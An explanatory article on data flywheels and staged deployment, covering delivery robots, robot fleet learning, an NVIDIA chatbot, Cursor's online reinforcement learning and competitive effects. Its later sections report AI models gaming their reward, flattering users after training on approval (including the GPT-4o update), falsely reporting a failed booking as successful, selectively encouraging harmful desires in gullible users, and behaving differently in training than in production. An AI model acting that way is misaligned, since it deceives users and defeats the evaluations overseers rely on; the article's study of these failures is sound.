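# Data flywheels and staged deployment of AI systems under safety constraints

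## What are data flywheels and staged deployment?

A data flywheel is a loop in which use of an AI system yields data that improves it, which leads to more use and more data. Staged deployment means widening a system's use step by step, with a decision before each step. Developers often combine them. A company deploys a system in a small setting, improves it with the resulting data, and treats the improvement as grounds for trying a larger setting. The larger setting then supplies data that the small one could not.

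Engineers also use "data flywheel" more narrowly. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model that operates computer screens, uses the term for a loop in which the model generates its own practice attempts and developers filter them to train the next version, without involving customers. The loops that matter for staged deployment depend on real use, so they expose people to a system that is still improving.

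### A delivery robot in three rounds

In a hypothetical example, a company has a wheeled robot that delivers parcels and lunches. The robot first works inside one office building, with an attendant walking behind it. The attendant steps in 40 times in the first 1,000 deliveries, mostly at glass doors and the lift. Engineers retrain the robot's software on recordings of those moments, and the attendant steps in only 5 times over the next 1,000 deliveries. Based on that result, the company lets the robot operate outside the building.

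In the second round, the robots work across a whole campus, where they encounter kerbs, rain, bicycles and crowds between lectures. Interventions jump back to 30 in 1,000 because no recording from the building contained a kerb. The company collects the new failures and retrains on them, and after a term the rate has fallen to 3 in 1,000. By then one attendant watches ten robots on a screen.

The third round is in a city district, where the failure rate rises again because the robots meet traffic and people who never agreed to share a pavement with them. If the company gets the rate down once more, it may expand to a second district with a bigger fleet. The failure rate falls during each round but jumps at the start of the next, which is why the decision to begin a new round matters so much.

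Starship Technologies (2026), a company founded in Tallinn in 2014, gives a similar account of itself. It announced that it would leave American university campuses and move more than 1,200 robots to grocery and food delivery in cities. Its chief executive, Ahti Heinla, called "closed, controlled environments" the right foundation because they gave the company "real-world delivery data that no lab could provide". But Fortune (2016) had reported that Starship's robots were about to start work in London, Bern and Düsseldorf, with employees driving them remotely until the machines knew the area. So the company went to city streets early and restricted the robots' independence instead. It also had a reason besides safety evidence for leaving the campuses. A Starship executive says in Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) that robots there got only about seven months of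 work a year.

Chicago, where Coco and Serve run delivery robots under a city pilot, illustrates the third round. In 2025 the two companies reported a handful of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles, according to Government Technology. Then a Coco robot broke the glass of a bus shelter. Coco said this was its first such collision in more than 1 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. If that is the true rate, 30,000 miles had only about a 3% chance of producing one. Other failures can't occur in a trial of a single robot, however many miles it travels. At the end of August 2026, several Coco robots rerouted at the same moment on leaving their station and clogged a sidewalk, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

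### Training data and safety evidence

Deployment produces training data and evidence about how often and how badly the system fails. The training data consists of records of situations, actions and results that engineers use to make the system more capable. A single delivery by a robot can contribute to both, but a large amount of training data does not guarantee good evidence about failures. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports 10 million deliveries, 22 million kilometres and about 200 million road crossings, all feeding a "continuous learning loop". It gives no count of collisions or rescues, so readers learn very little about how safe the robots are.

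Training and evaluation also require different records. For training, difficult cases are the most useful. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a fleet of drawer-opening robots that upload every human takeover but only a sample of the routine successes. This is sensible for training, but the uploads are a poor basis for estimating the failure rate unless someone also counts the omitted successes. For evaluation, the survey recommends recording every attempted task, including aborted ones.

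Developers cannot use the same records for both training and testing. *Physical AI* describes one turn of the flywheel as four steps: collect data, clean it, retrain, and accept the new version only if it beats the old one on a test set from conditions not included in training. Developers also have to refresh the test set, because each decision to accept or reject a version fits the system a little more closely to that particular test.

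Forty recordings of glass doors might be enough to fix a robot's trouble with them, but showing that failures are rare takes far more data. According to the survey, twenty trials without a failure still leave a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the chance of failure. A robot that fails one delivery in seven would still complete twenty in a row about one time in twenty.

The last difference causes the most trouble. Training data keeps much of its value when the system changes, but safety evidence applies directly only to the version and setting it came from. The office robot's 5 interventions in 1,000 deliveries describe one version of the software in one building. The same limit applies to a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that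 developers state the deployment context a case covers and the changes that would invalidate it. Because a flywheel changes the system and staged deployment changes the context, somebody has to judge how much the old evidence still counts. It is still worth something, since the new version usually resembles the last one.

### The usual stages

Testing a system before any real use is called pre-deployment evaluation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists tests on scenarios kept out of training, stress tests in a simulator, and replay in a "digital twin", a software copy of the real installation. Developers then commonly move through five stages, though many skip or merge some.

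The first is shadow mode, in which the system runs on live inputs and records what it would have done while a person or an older system does the actual work. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes starting a hospital system this way, with no radiologist seeing its output. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment on software upgrades for robot-like agents. In an average run, shadow mode exposed 17 cases of drift from policy and 8 of unstable retrying that tests in a closed sandbox had missed. The unstable retrying appeared only under live timing. Because the system never acts in shadow mode, nobody sees how the world would have responded.

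The next stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI, for example, paused its staff's access to a model after internal use revealed failures that its evaluations had missed, and later restored access (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

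The next stage is a beta test, a release to a limited group of invited users to learn about the system's effects. For example, a few dozen vetted business customers might get early access.

Limited public use can mean a "canary release", in which a developer sends a small share of live traffic to the new version and compares it with the old one. It can also mean a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets a firm test a product on a limited scale under supervision. Chicago's delivery robot pilot resembles a sandbox. City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* describes special permits, with terms managed by two city departments, for businesses that fit no existing licence.

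The last stage is general use, when the product is available to all its intended users, as ChatGPT is. Monitoring should continue, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends delaying this stage until the developer has tested both the monitoring and the means of withdrawing the product.

Developers deploy models in stages because tests on stored data cannot fully predict live behaviour. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview study of practitioners titled "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all publicly committed to staged deployment. Much of the method comes from ordinary software engineering, but *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that its transfer to AI models has had little formal study where conditions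 are changing. For example, a new model may look worse than its predecessor after a week only because the cases it handled that week were harder.

Iterative deployment means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from each before releasing the next. It differs from staged deployment, which gradually releases one system to more people. AI companies usually do both at once.

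### What a developer can restrict

The stages are shorthand for restrictions that a developer can tighten or loosen separately. Engineers call the places, users, tasks and conditions permitted for a system its operating limits or, for vehicles, its "operational design domain".

AI companies most readily restrict who can use a system. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares internal use, access for trusted customers and public access for models that could help with cyberattacks. By its illustrative estimates for June 2026, only internal use of the most advanced models fell clearly below its proposed limit on expected harm. Companies can also restrict where a system operates, such as by keeping a robot on a campus, or which tasks it performs. A hospital system, for example, might be allowed only to draft reports for chest X-rays. Limits on actions are narrower still. Both Chicago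 companies told CBS News that their robots cannot exceed 5 miles per hour and that they slow down near pedestrians. Deployments can also be restricted in scale, which for robots means how many are in use. Ohio State University relies on 125, according to Axios.

Human supervision is the restriction most closely tied to the flywheel. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes software that checks shipping records. At first it only suggests answers, and human auditors continue to review every case. Their decisions protect customers from the software's mistakes and also give it correct answers to learn from, at no extra cost. The system's rules are revised after five similar errors accumulate. As accuracy rises, high-confidence cases can begin to skip review. That saves labour, but it also ends the supply of human answers for those cases, so confident mistakes become harder to notice. Driverless cars go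 through a similar change when the safety driver gets out, so the industry counts rider-only miles, the miles a car drives with no human driver in it.

### Reversibility

Deciding before each step whether to proceed is more useful if the developer can also roll back, which means withdrawing a system or returning to an earlier version after a problem appears. Rollback takes some preparation. *Reshaping the SDLC* points out that a model depends on particular data pipelines and settings, so restoring the old model alone may leave a mismatched system.

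How far a developer can roll back a model depends mainly on who holds it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and gives customers access over the internet can monitor and slow use, cut off an account, patch the model or retire it, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A developer can instead publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. People can then copy, alter and redistribute the model out of the developer's sight, and the developer cannot make them delete it, even after publishing a better one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore calls such releases irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that users can also strip out the safety features and pass on the altered version.

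Once a developer publishes weights, it also cannot see how people use the downloaded copies, so it gets training data and learns of failures from them only when users choose to report back. Both considerations favour publishing weights last. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested releasing research papers first, then hosted access, then the weights.

Even a service that its owner can switch off in a minute is only partly reversible, because rollback prevents further exposure but doesn't undo past harm. *Physical AI* notes, "A spilled sample remains lost after rollback." Similarly, a Chicago man told reporters that he needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot, and no decision by the city about the robots' permits could undo that injury.

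### The central disagreement

Some argue that many failures appear only in real use, so developers learn through limited deployment how to make the next system safe. OpenAI takes this view in *How we think about safety and alignment*, although it at first withheld its GPT-2 model over fears of misuse. Others argue that developers should show that a system is reliable before exposing people to it. In a statement on the US Senate's website, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asks developers to do this for any AI that could be catastrophically dangerous. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports a similar demand for high-confidence safety cases for systems above set levels of capability.

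Much of the debate is about how much developers can learn without real use. In the case called learning by doing, only use reveals a technology's harms, and laboratory study or the passage of time does not. Millar and Heppner (2023) take an intermediate position in *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*. They ask that people who share a street with an experimental machine get protections like those of subjects in a medical trial, including informed consent, reports of adverse events and rules for ending the experiment, but they do not ask for onerous testing before release.

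Chicago has had a smaller version of this dispute over a robot pilot. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by letting the city see what works. By then, more than 800 residents had signed a petition, quoted in Robotics and Automation News, to pause the robots until the city releases its findings on safety and disability access and holds a public hearing on them.

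## How does data from a limited deployment make a system more capable?

Use improves an AI system only if somebody turns the records of that use into training examples, retrains the system on them and checks that the new version is better. These steps are much the same for a robot arm and a chatbot.

Most records are routine, so the developer first selects those worth learning from. Each selected record then needs a label, such as "task succeeded", "operator took over" or "user rejected this". If a new version trained on the labelled records passes its tests, the developer deploys it, and its new mistakes supply the next batch of records.

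### The loop as a formula

*Physical AI* also writes the four steps of its loop as formulas. In the slightly simpler notation used here, k counts the turns of the loop.

- **Bₖ = Collect(πₖ, Aₖ).** The policy πₖ is the current version of the system, meaning the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does. Aₖ is the collection plan, which covers where the robots work and what they upload. Running the policy under the plan produces a batch of records, Bₖ.
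- **Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ Curate(Bₖ).** The developer selects, cleans and labels the batch, then adds it to all the earlier training data, Dₖ.
- **(π̃, Wₖ₊₁) = TrainAndCalibrate(Dₖ₊₁, Wₖ).** The enlarged dataset has two uses. It trains a candidate policy, π̃, and it corrects W, the developer's simulator of the world the robots work in.
- **πₖ₊₁ = Accept(π̃, πₖ; E).** E is the test set kept out of training, and the current policy stays in use unless the candidate beats it there.

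In the survey's fleet of drawer-opening robots, the uploads include human takeovers and any pull whose force falls outside the normal range. Curation turns each takeover into a demonstration of how to recover, labeled as the operator's actions rather than the robot's. Retraining also includes refitting the simulated drawer. The acceptance test uses unfamiliar drawers at the site where the failures happened and at other sites, so engineers notice if a fix for one building has caused problems in another.

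The current policy, πₖ, appears in the first line, so a system's behaviour shapes the data it will learn from, which is both the main strength and the main weakness of deployment data.

### Which records are worth most?

Deployment records are useful because they contain the system's actual mistakes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, note that robots trained only to imitate people make compounding errors. A small slip puts the robot in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, so it has nothing to imitate and slips further. More demonstrations by skilled people may never include that position, but records from a day of the robot's own work probably will.

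A human takeover is especially useful because it records both a situation the system could not handle and an example of a better response, whereas an unassisted failure records only the situation. A rejected suggestion gives even less information, since the user has not shown what would have been better, but users can produce millions of rejections at no extra cost. Routine successes add little, but developers need to keep some. In *RL-ADA*, Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji (2026) retrain a customer-service model on a mix of 70% failures and 30% successes, because a model trained only on its failures may get worse at what it already did well.

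In principle, the developer should collect whatever data promises the largest improvement per unit of cost, according to the survey *Physical AI*. Nobody can calculate that improvement in advance, so developers use substitutes, such as how unfamiliar a record looks. These can mislead, because new wallpaper behind a drawer makes a record look unfamiliar but has nothing to do with opening the drawer. Discarding data can also help. The survey describes CUPID, a method Agia and colleagues used to estimate how much each demonstration helped or hurt a robot's eventual performance. On a simulated benchmark, they matched the best existing results with less than a third of the data.

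### Why cheap detection of success matters

Labelling is often the slowest step, and flywheels have worked best where a machine can easily detect its own success. Early large-scale work on robot learning concentrated on grasping because a robot can sense whether it is holding something. *Physical AI* cites Levine and colleagues (2018), who recorded more than 800,000 grasp attempts on up to 14 robots. A person spending five seconds on each label would need over 1,100 hours to label them all. Kalashnikov and colleagues (2018) used more than 580,000 attempts to train a system that picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time.

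Judging whether a robot has folded a shirt properly is much harder. Either people do it, which is expensive, or the developer trains a second model to do it, and that model makes its own mistakes. The next three cases differ mostly in how their developers get labels, which largely explains how fast each loop runs.

### Robots that learn from human help

In Sirius-Fleet, a system from the University of Texas at Austin, a robot arm works alone until software predicts trouble and alerts a person, who can take control. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two detectors. A failure detector learns from the moments just before past takeovers, and a novelty detector measures how different a scene is from anything in the robot's records. Both use predictions of what the cameras will show a few steps ahead, so that the system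 can alert the person before an accident happens.

The researchers began with 50 human demonstrations of each task and then ran three rounds of 100 attempts per task. People watched every attempt in the first round, because the detectors had no human takeovers to train on yet. In later rounds, people watched only when the detectors alerted them. After each round, the researchers retrained both the policy and the detectors. The robots' unaided success rose by 13% on 12 simulated tasks and by 45% on 10 real ones. With human help, success stayed above 95%, and requests for help became rarer.

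The 95% rate is for a robot and a person working together, so a company that removed the person would get the lower, unaided rate. The dataset also records a failure only when somebody stepped in, so a hazard that none of the five operators noticed would be labeled as normal work. The tasks were slow enough for a person to take over in time, and Liu and colleagues expect faster tasks to be harder.

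Physical Intelligence's method, called RECAP, learns from the robot's own attempts as well as from corrections. People judge whether each attempt succeeded. A second model, the value function, learns from those judgements to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. This estimate lets the developer score individual actions. For example, if the estimate falls from 100 steps to 70 over ten steps, the robot has done 30 steps' worth of work in ten, so the action scores +20. If the estimate stayed at 100, the score would be −10.

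The training software then labels actions that score above a threshold "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". The robot trains on all of them. When deployed, it always receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training. This makes even clumsy attempts useful for training. The software always labels human corrections positive, which assumes the humans are right.

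Amin and colleagues tested the method on several jobs:

| Task | Data collected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no human corrections | 50% more items per hour; success above 90% after one round |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour after the second round |
| Folding one shirt with the collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, no human corrections | 97% success |

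Adding the robots' own experience more than doubled output per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso-making and a more varied laundry task. The baseline was the same model trained on demonstrations, so the gain comes from the deployment data.

The box results also show that whether a developer accepts a new version can depend on the measure used. The success rate rose in both rounds, but output per hour fell after the first round before it doubled. A developer who judged new versions by speed would have rejected the first one, even though it was more reliable.

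Corrections have limits. A takeover disrupts the task, operators vary in quality, and stepping in does little to teach a robot to work faster. Amin and colleagues therefore use corrections for large mistakes and the robot's own attempts for refinement. They also retrain from the original model each time, rather than from the latest version, because this helps to avoid drift over many rounds. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, but people still have to judge results, step in and reset the scene, for example by unfolding the laundry.

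### An office assistant with few complaints to learn from

NVIDIA runs an internal chatbot for more than 30,000 employees, about 800 of whom use it each week. One model routes each question to one of seven specialised parts, such as the one for company policies. Another rewrites the question to make a search more likely to find the answer. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports what NVIDIA could learn from three months of use.

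Employees gave 729 thumbs up and 495 thumbs down, or about one rating for every twenty questions at the usual 2,000 questions a week. A thumbs down doesn't identify the cause, so staff had to work it out. They traced 26 complaints to routing, including a question about vacation days in Canada that had gone to the part of the system holding the calendar of public holidays. They estimated that bad rewriting caused about another 3% of the complaints. More than 90% had other causes, which the project left for later.

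To find more routing errors, NVIDIA's team had a language model screen the questions. It flagged 140, of which only 32 were real errors. The team added those 32 corrections to 729 existing examples, removed duplicates and trained a much smaller model on 60% of what remained. On the rest, the small model routed 96% of questions correctly, up from 14% before this training. That matched the accuracy of the model it replaced, which was almost nine times its size. The small model was also cheaper and answered in 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26.

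The evidence on rewriting is weaker. The team found ten errors and chose four as usable examples. A large model generated 5,000 artificial examples from these four, and the retrained rewriter scored 77.5% against 73.8% for the old one. But only a tenth of the examples, about 500, were used for testing, so a gap of that size could plausibly be chance. The test questions also came from the same four examples, so the score is weak evidence of whether employees now get better answers.

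### A code editor that learns from a keystroke

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. That choice serves as feedback, so nobody has to label the data. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the feature handles more than 400 million requests a day.

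They explain the training with a simplified scoring rule. The model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion's expected score is positive only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%, so a model trained to maximise its score learns to suggest nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. The training calculation requires data from the exact version being trained, so Cursor must release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

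The resulting model, which C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates to 12 September, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers got about as much useful help with fewer interruptions. This is an improvement, but it mostly reflects better decisions about when to make a suggestion and is not strong evidence that the model got better at writing code.

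Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they released a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned to game its score, a danger in any loop that trains on user reactions. When versions are five hours apart, developers have to rely largely on automated tests to decide whether to release each one.

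### What a restricted system cannot learn

Staged deployment limits where a system may operate, and the system collects data only there. The delivery robot that had never left its office building had no recordings of kerbs. Data on familiar situations can also mislead if the deployment site has an unusual mix of them. If a robot fails at 1% of dry crossings and 20% of wet ones, it fails about 2% of the time on a sunny campus where 5% of crossings are wet. In a rainy city where half are wet, the same robot fails more than 10% of the time. A developer who recorded the weather could predict this increase, but could not make the same correction for a situation missing from the records.

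The same bias arises inside the permitted area, because the data include results only for the actions the system chose. When Cursor's model shows no suggestion, for example, users have nothing to accept or reject. Training methods of this kind therefore include some random variation, so that the model occasionally tries actions it would normally avoid. Amin and colleagues concede that their robots explore little and depend on chance variation and human corrections to discover new approaches. Safety rules often forbid such experiments. A developer can let a code editor make an unusual suggestion at random, but should be much more careful about letting a delivery robot cross a road in an unusual way.

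More data of the same kind also helps less and less. A meta-analysis by Sartor and Thompson (2025) of 327 papers, cited in *Physical AI*, found that robot performance generally improves as a power law in the amount of data. Under a power law, each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error. If that error is proportional to N^(−0.3), where N is the number of deliveries and the exponent is only an example, each doubling removes about 19% of it. Starting from 1,000 deliveries, the first doubling takes another 1,000 deliveries, and the tenth takes another 512,000.

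Varied data improves a system more than a larger amount of similar data. The survey reports that Lin and colleagues (2025) trained robots with data from handheld grippers and found that success in new places grew with the number of different environments and objects in the data. Extra demonstrations in places already covered soon stopped helping. Using this finding, four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon to train robots that succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in new environments. A company that has run its robots in one building for a year may therefore learn more from a week in a second building than from another year in the first. This gives developers a reason to widen a deployment whether or not the system is safe enough for it.

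Larger fleets speed up the loop, but not in proportion to the number of robots. *Physical AI* describes an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2026) in which one robot took about 174 minutes to reach 80% success and four robots learning together took 72. For very precise work, data may not be the bottleneck. In simulations by Xu and colleagues (2026), the number of demonstrations needed grew without bound as the required precision approached the limit of what the whole system could achieve. Adding a wrist camera moved that limit.

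Finally, a developer may have useful data that it is not allowed to use. Shukla and colleagues could not freely store complete questions and answers, even though the users were NVIDIA's own employees, and they had to remove personal information from what they kept. Many contracts with business customers bar the developer from training on customer data. Such a deployment still earns money, and customers may still report faults, but it adds little or nothing to the flywheel.

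### How far can simulation replace real use?

Simulation avoids the privacy problem and costs far less. Narayanan and colleagues trained a bank's customer-service model without real customers. A second model played customers who tried to cause errors, and a third model judged the conversations. Over five matches, with retraining between them, the share of the 12 test scenarios in which the service model chose the right tool rose from 75% to 100%. The share of conversations that met every requirement rose from 25% to 50%, but a third failed outright both before and after the training. With only 12 scenarios, these figures are only indicative, and the team has not yet tested the training loop on live customers.

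Simulation can produce very large amounts of training data for robots. *Physical AI* reports that NVIDIA's GR00T N1 project generated 780,000 simulated robot movements in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration. Each simulated example is less useful than a real one, but this volume can make up the difference. In a study by Tian and colleagues (2025), fewer than 1,600 simulated examples worked as well as 200 real ones on four tasks, a ratio of less than eight to one. However, the real and simulated versions of those tasks were closely matched, and the survey cautions against expecting the same ratio elsewhere. So far, simulation has worked best on tasks whose outcome depends on shapes and positions.

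Software is easier to simulate than the physical world, but Jackson and colleagues, who train Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, say that the hardest part to reproduce is the person giving the instructions. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that they behave differently during training than in production. This is a more serious problem than an inaccurate simulator, because a model might then behave well only in the simulation.

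Simulation also depends on the real data it is supposed to replace. In the survey's formula, each batch of deployment data recalibrates the simulator, and NVIDIA's 5,000 artificial questions were based on four real complaints. Simulation can expand on what a developer has learned from use and cover dangerous situations that somebody has anticipated, but it is much worse at producing unanticipated ones, such as an unexpected kerb.

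### Does deploying early create a lasting lead?

If data improves a product and a better product attracts more users, the first company to deploy might become impossible to catch. Any company that believes this has a reason to hurry. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright find that the first company gains such a lead only under certain conditions.

In the model of Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, an established firm competes with a newcomer over many periods. Each product has a basic value plus a value from learning, f(N), which grows with the number N of past periods in which the firm served the market. If a firm served everyone from now on, its learning would be worth

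L = f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that firms give to the next period relative to the present one. The newcomer wins if its lead in basic value is at least (1 − δ) × (L of the established firm − L of the newcomer). This condition compares everything the two firms stand to learn, and the data they already hold is only the starting point.

Suppose that the basic products are equally good. The established firm has learned all it can, and its learning is worth 10 per period. The newcomer has a better algorithm but less data, so its learning is worth 4 now, 8 in the next period and 12 from then on. To attract customers, it has to sell at 6 below cost in the first period and 2 below cost in the second, after which it earns 2 per period. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the later profits outweigh the losses and the newcomer takes the market despite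 starting with less data. If δ is 0.5, they don't, and the established firm keeps the market. The calculation assumes that the newcomer can afford the early losses, which a small company may not be able to do.

A data lead can fade for more ordinary reasons too. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright point out that a smart thermostat learns a household's preferences quickly, so rivals soon caught up with Nest, the first producer. Data can also go out of date, and competitors can buy a substitute for it or copy any improvement they can see. Data that improves the product only for the customer who produced it makes that customer reluctant to leave but doesn't attract new ones. A firm is best protected when its data both keeps existing customers and attracts new ones. Even then, in *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright consider the effect usually weaker than that of an ordinary network,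 such as a telephone system, where each new user directly makes the product more valuable to the others.

Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that language model developers can get training data from open sources or buy it, so access to data does not currently keep newcomers out. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that market power comes increasingly from controlling the feedback loops that generate future data, and uses Google's search monopoly as her case. The two arguments are partly about different kinds of data, since a newcomer that can buy a collection of text still can't buy the reactions of another company's users to its own model.

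Coding tools provide some more direct evidence. Cursor's method is easy to copy. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes how the open-source project RLinf rebuilt the loop with a small change to an existing code editor plug-in, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. GitHub has also used reinforcement learning and repeated updates to improve a rival product. Copying the method wouldn't give a competitor 400 million requests a day, and Jackson and colleagues say their noisy training signal needs large batches to make progress. But they report gains of only a few per cent, which a rival with a better underlying model could probably overcome. So early deployment looks like a useful head start for language models, but the case that it locks in a winner is weak.

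A company's lead from deploying early should last longest in markets where rare situations matter most. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems. A moderate amount of driving might bring such a system to 90% accuracy, but most of the economic value comes from improving it from there to 99.99%, which takes far more driving. A company that starts early can therefore stay ahead for years. Early mistakes in these products can also kill people, so the commercial incentive to deploy early is strongest in the same markets that call for the most caution.

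## Can learning from users make a system worse?

A data flywheel improves a system at whatever its training signal measures. If the signal is users' approval, the system can get better at winning approval while becoming less accurate or less useful. The best-known result is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should correct them. Training on the failures that developers have seen carries a different risk, since it may remove those failures but leave their cause in place.

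### How approval can train flattery

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to confirm something false. The chatbot could agree or correct the user. Companies usually train a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people will like, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct them, the training makes agreement more common.

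Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the size of the effect. Let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with the false claim, g the average extra reward for agreeing, and β the strength of the training. When the training is weak, the share of agreeing answers changes by about

β × p(1 − p) × g.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with a false claim before training (p = 0.3), agreeing earns an average of 0.5 in extra reward (g = 0.5), and the strength of optimization, β, is 1. Agreement then rises by about 10 percentage points. If β is 4 and every agreeing answer earns the same bonus, the exact version of the formula puts agreement at 76%. If the model almost never accepts the false claim at first, p is close to zero and training has little agreement to amplify.

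Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring of several answers made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the others. So training on approval produces flattery on a large minority of questions like these.

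They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because someone with a misconception tends to like answers that confirm it. Ratings from a deployed product almost always come from the person who asked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users and ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. That month's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one change added a reward for thumbs up and a penalty for thumbs down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

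OpenAI's tests on stored prompts generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It had to weigh the good test results against the testers' unease, and it went with the test results. The A/B test was unlikely to catch sycophancy because it measured user approval, which the new training signal also rewarded.

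The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The update had reached everyone before the problem became clear, so a slower rollout would have exposed fewer people.

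OpenAI published two explanations. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The second, on 2 May, also criticised the release process. OpenAI said that it would:

- add sycophancy tests, and block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good;
- give hands-on testers more say;
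- sometimes let volunteers try a version before release;
- announce even subtle updates.

It called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes.

### What happens when researchers train on user feedback?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already warned of behaviour worse than flattery in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small chatbots on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. The chatbots started with safety training and mostly behaved well at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, when a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, because the simulated user couldn't see the error and gave a better rating.

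In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded a therapy chatbot for encouraging harmful desires, such as drug use. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change after training, so a developer who looked only at those scores and average user satisfaction would have missed the problem.

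Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to be exploitable. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users are more sycophantic than the models they talk to, while real people are less sycophantic than those models. The 2024 results therefore show what behavior this kind of training can produce, but not how often that behavior would occur with real customers.

Meta has tested a version of the loop on real customers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot partly to attract "Love" reactions, a heart that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers compared three versions, each on at least a million live prompts, with different weights on the Love reward:

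| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |
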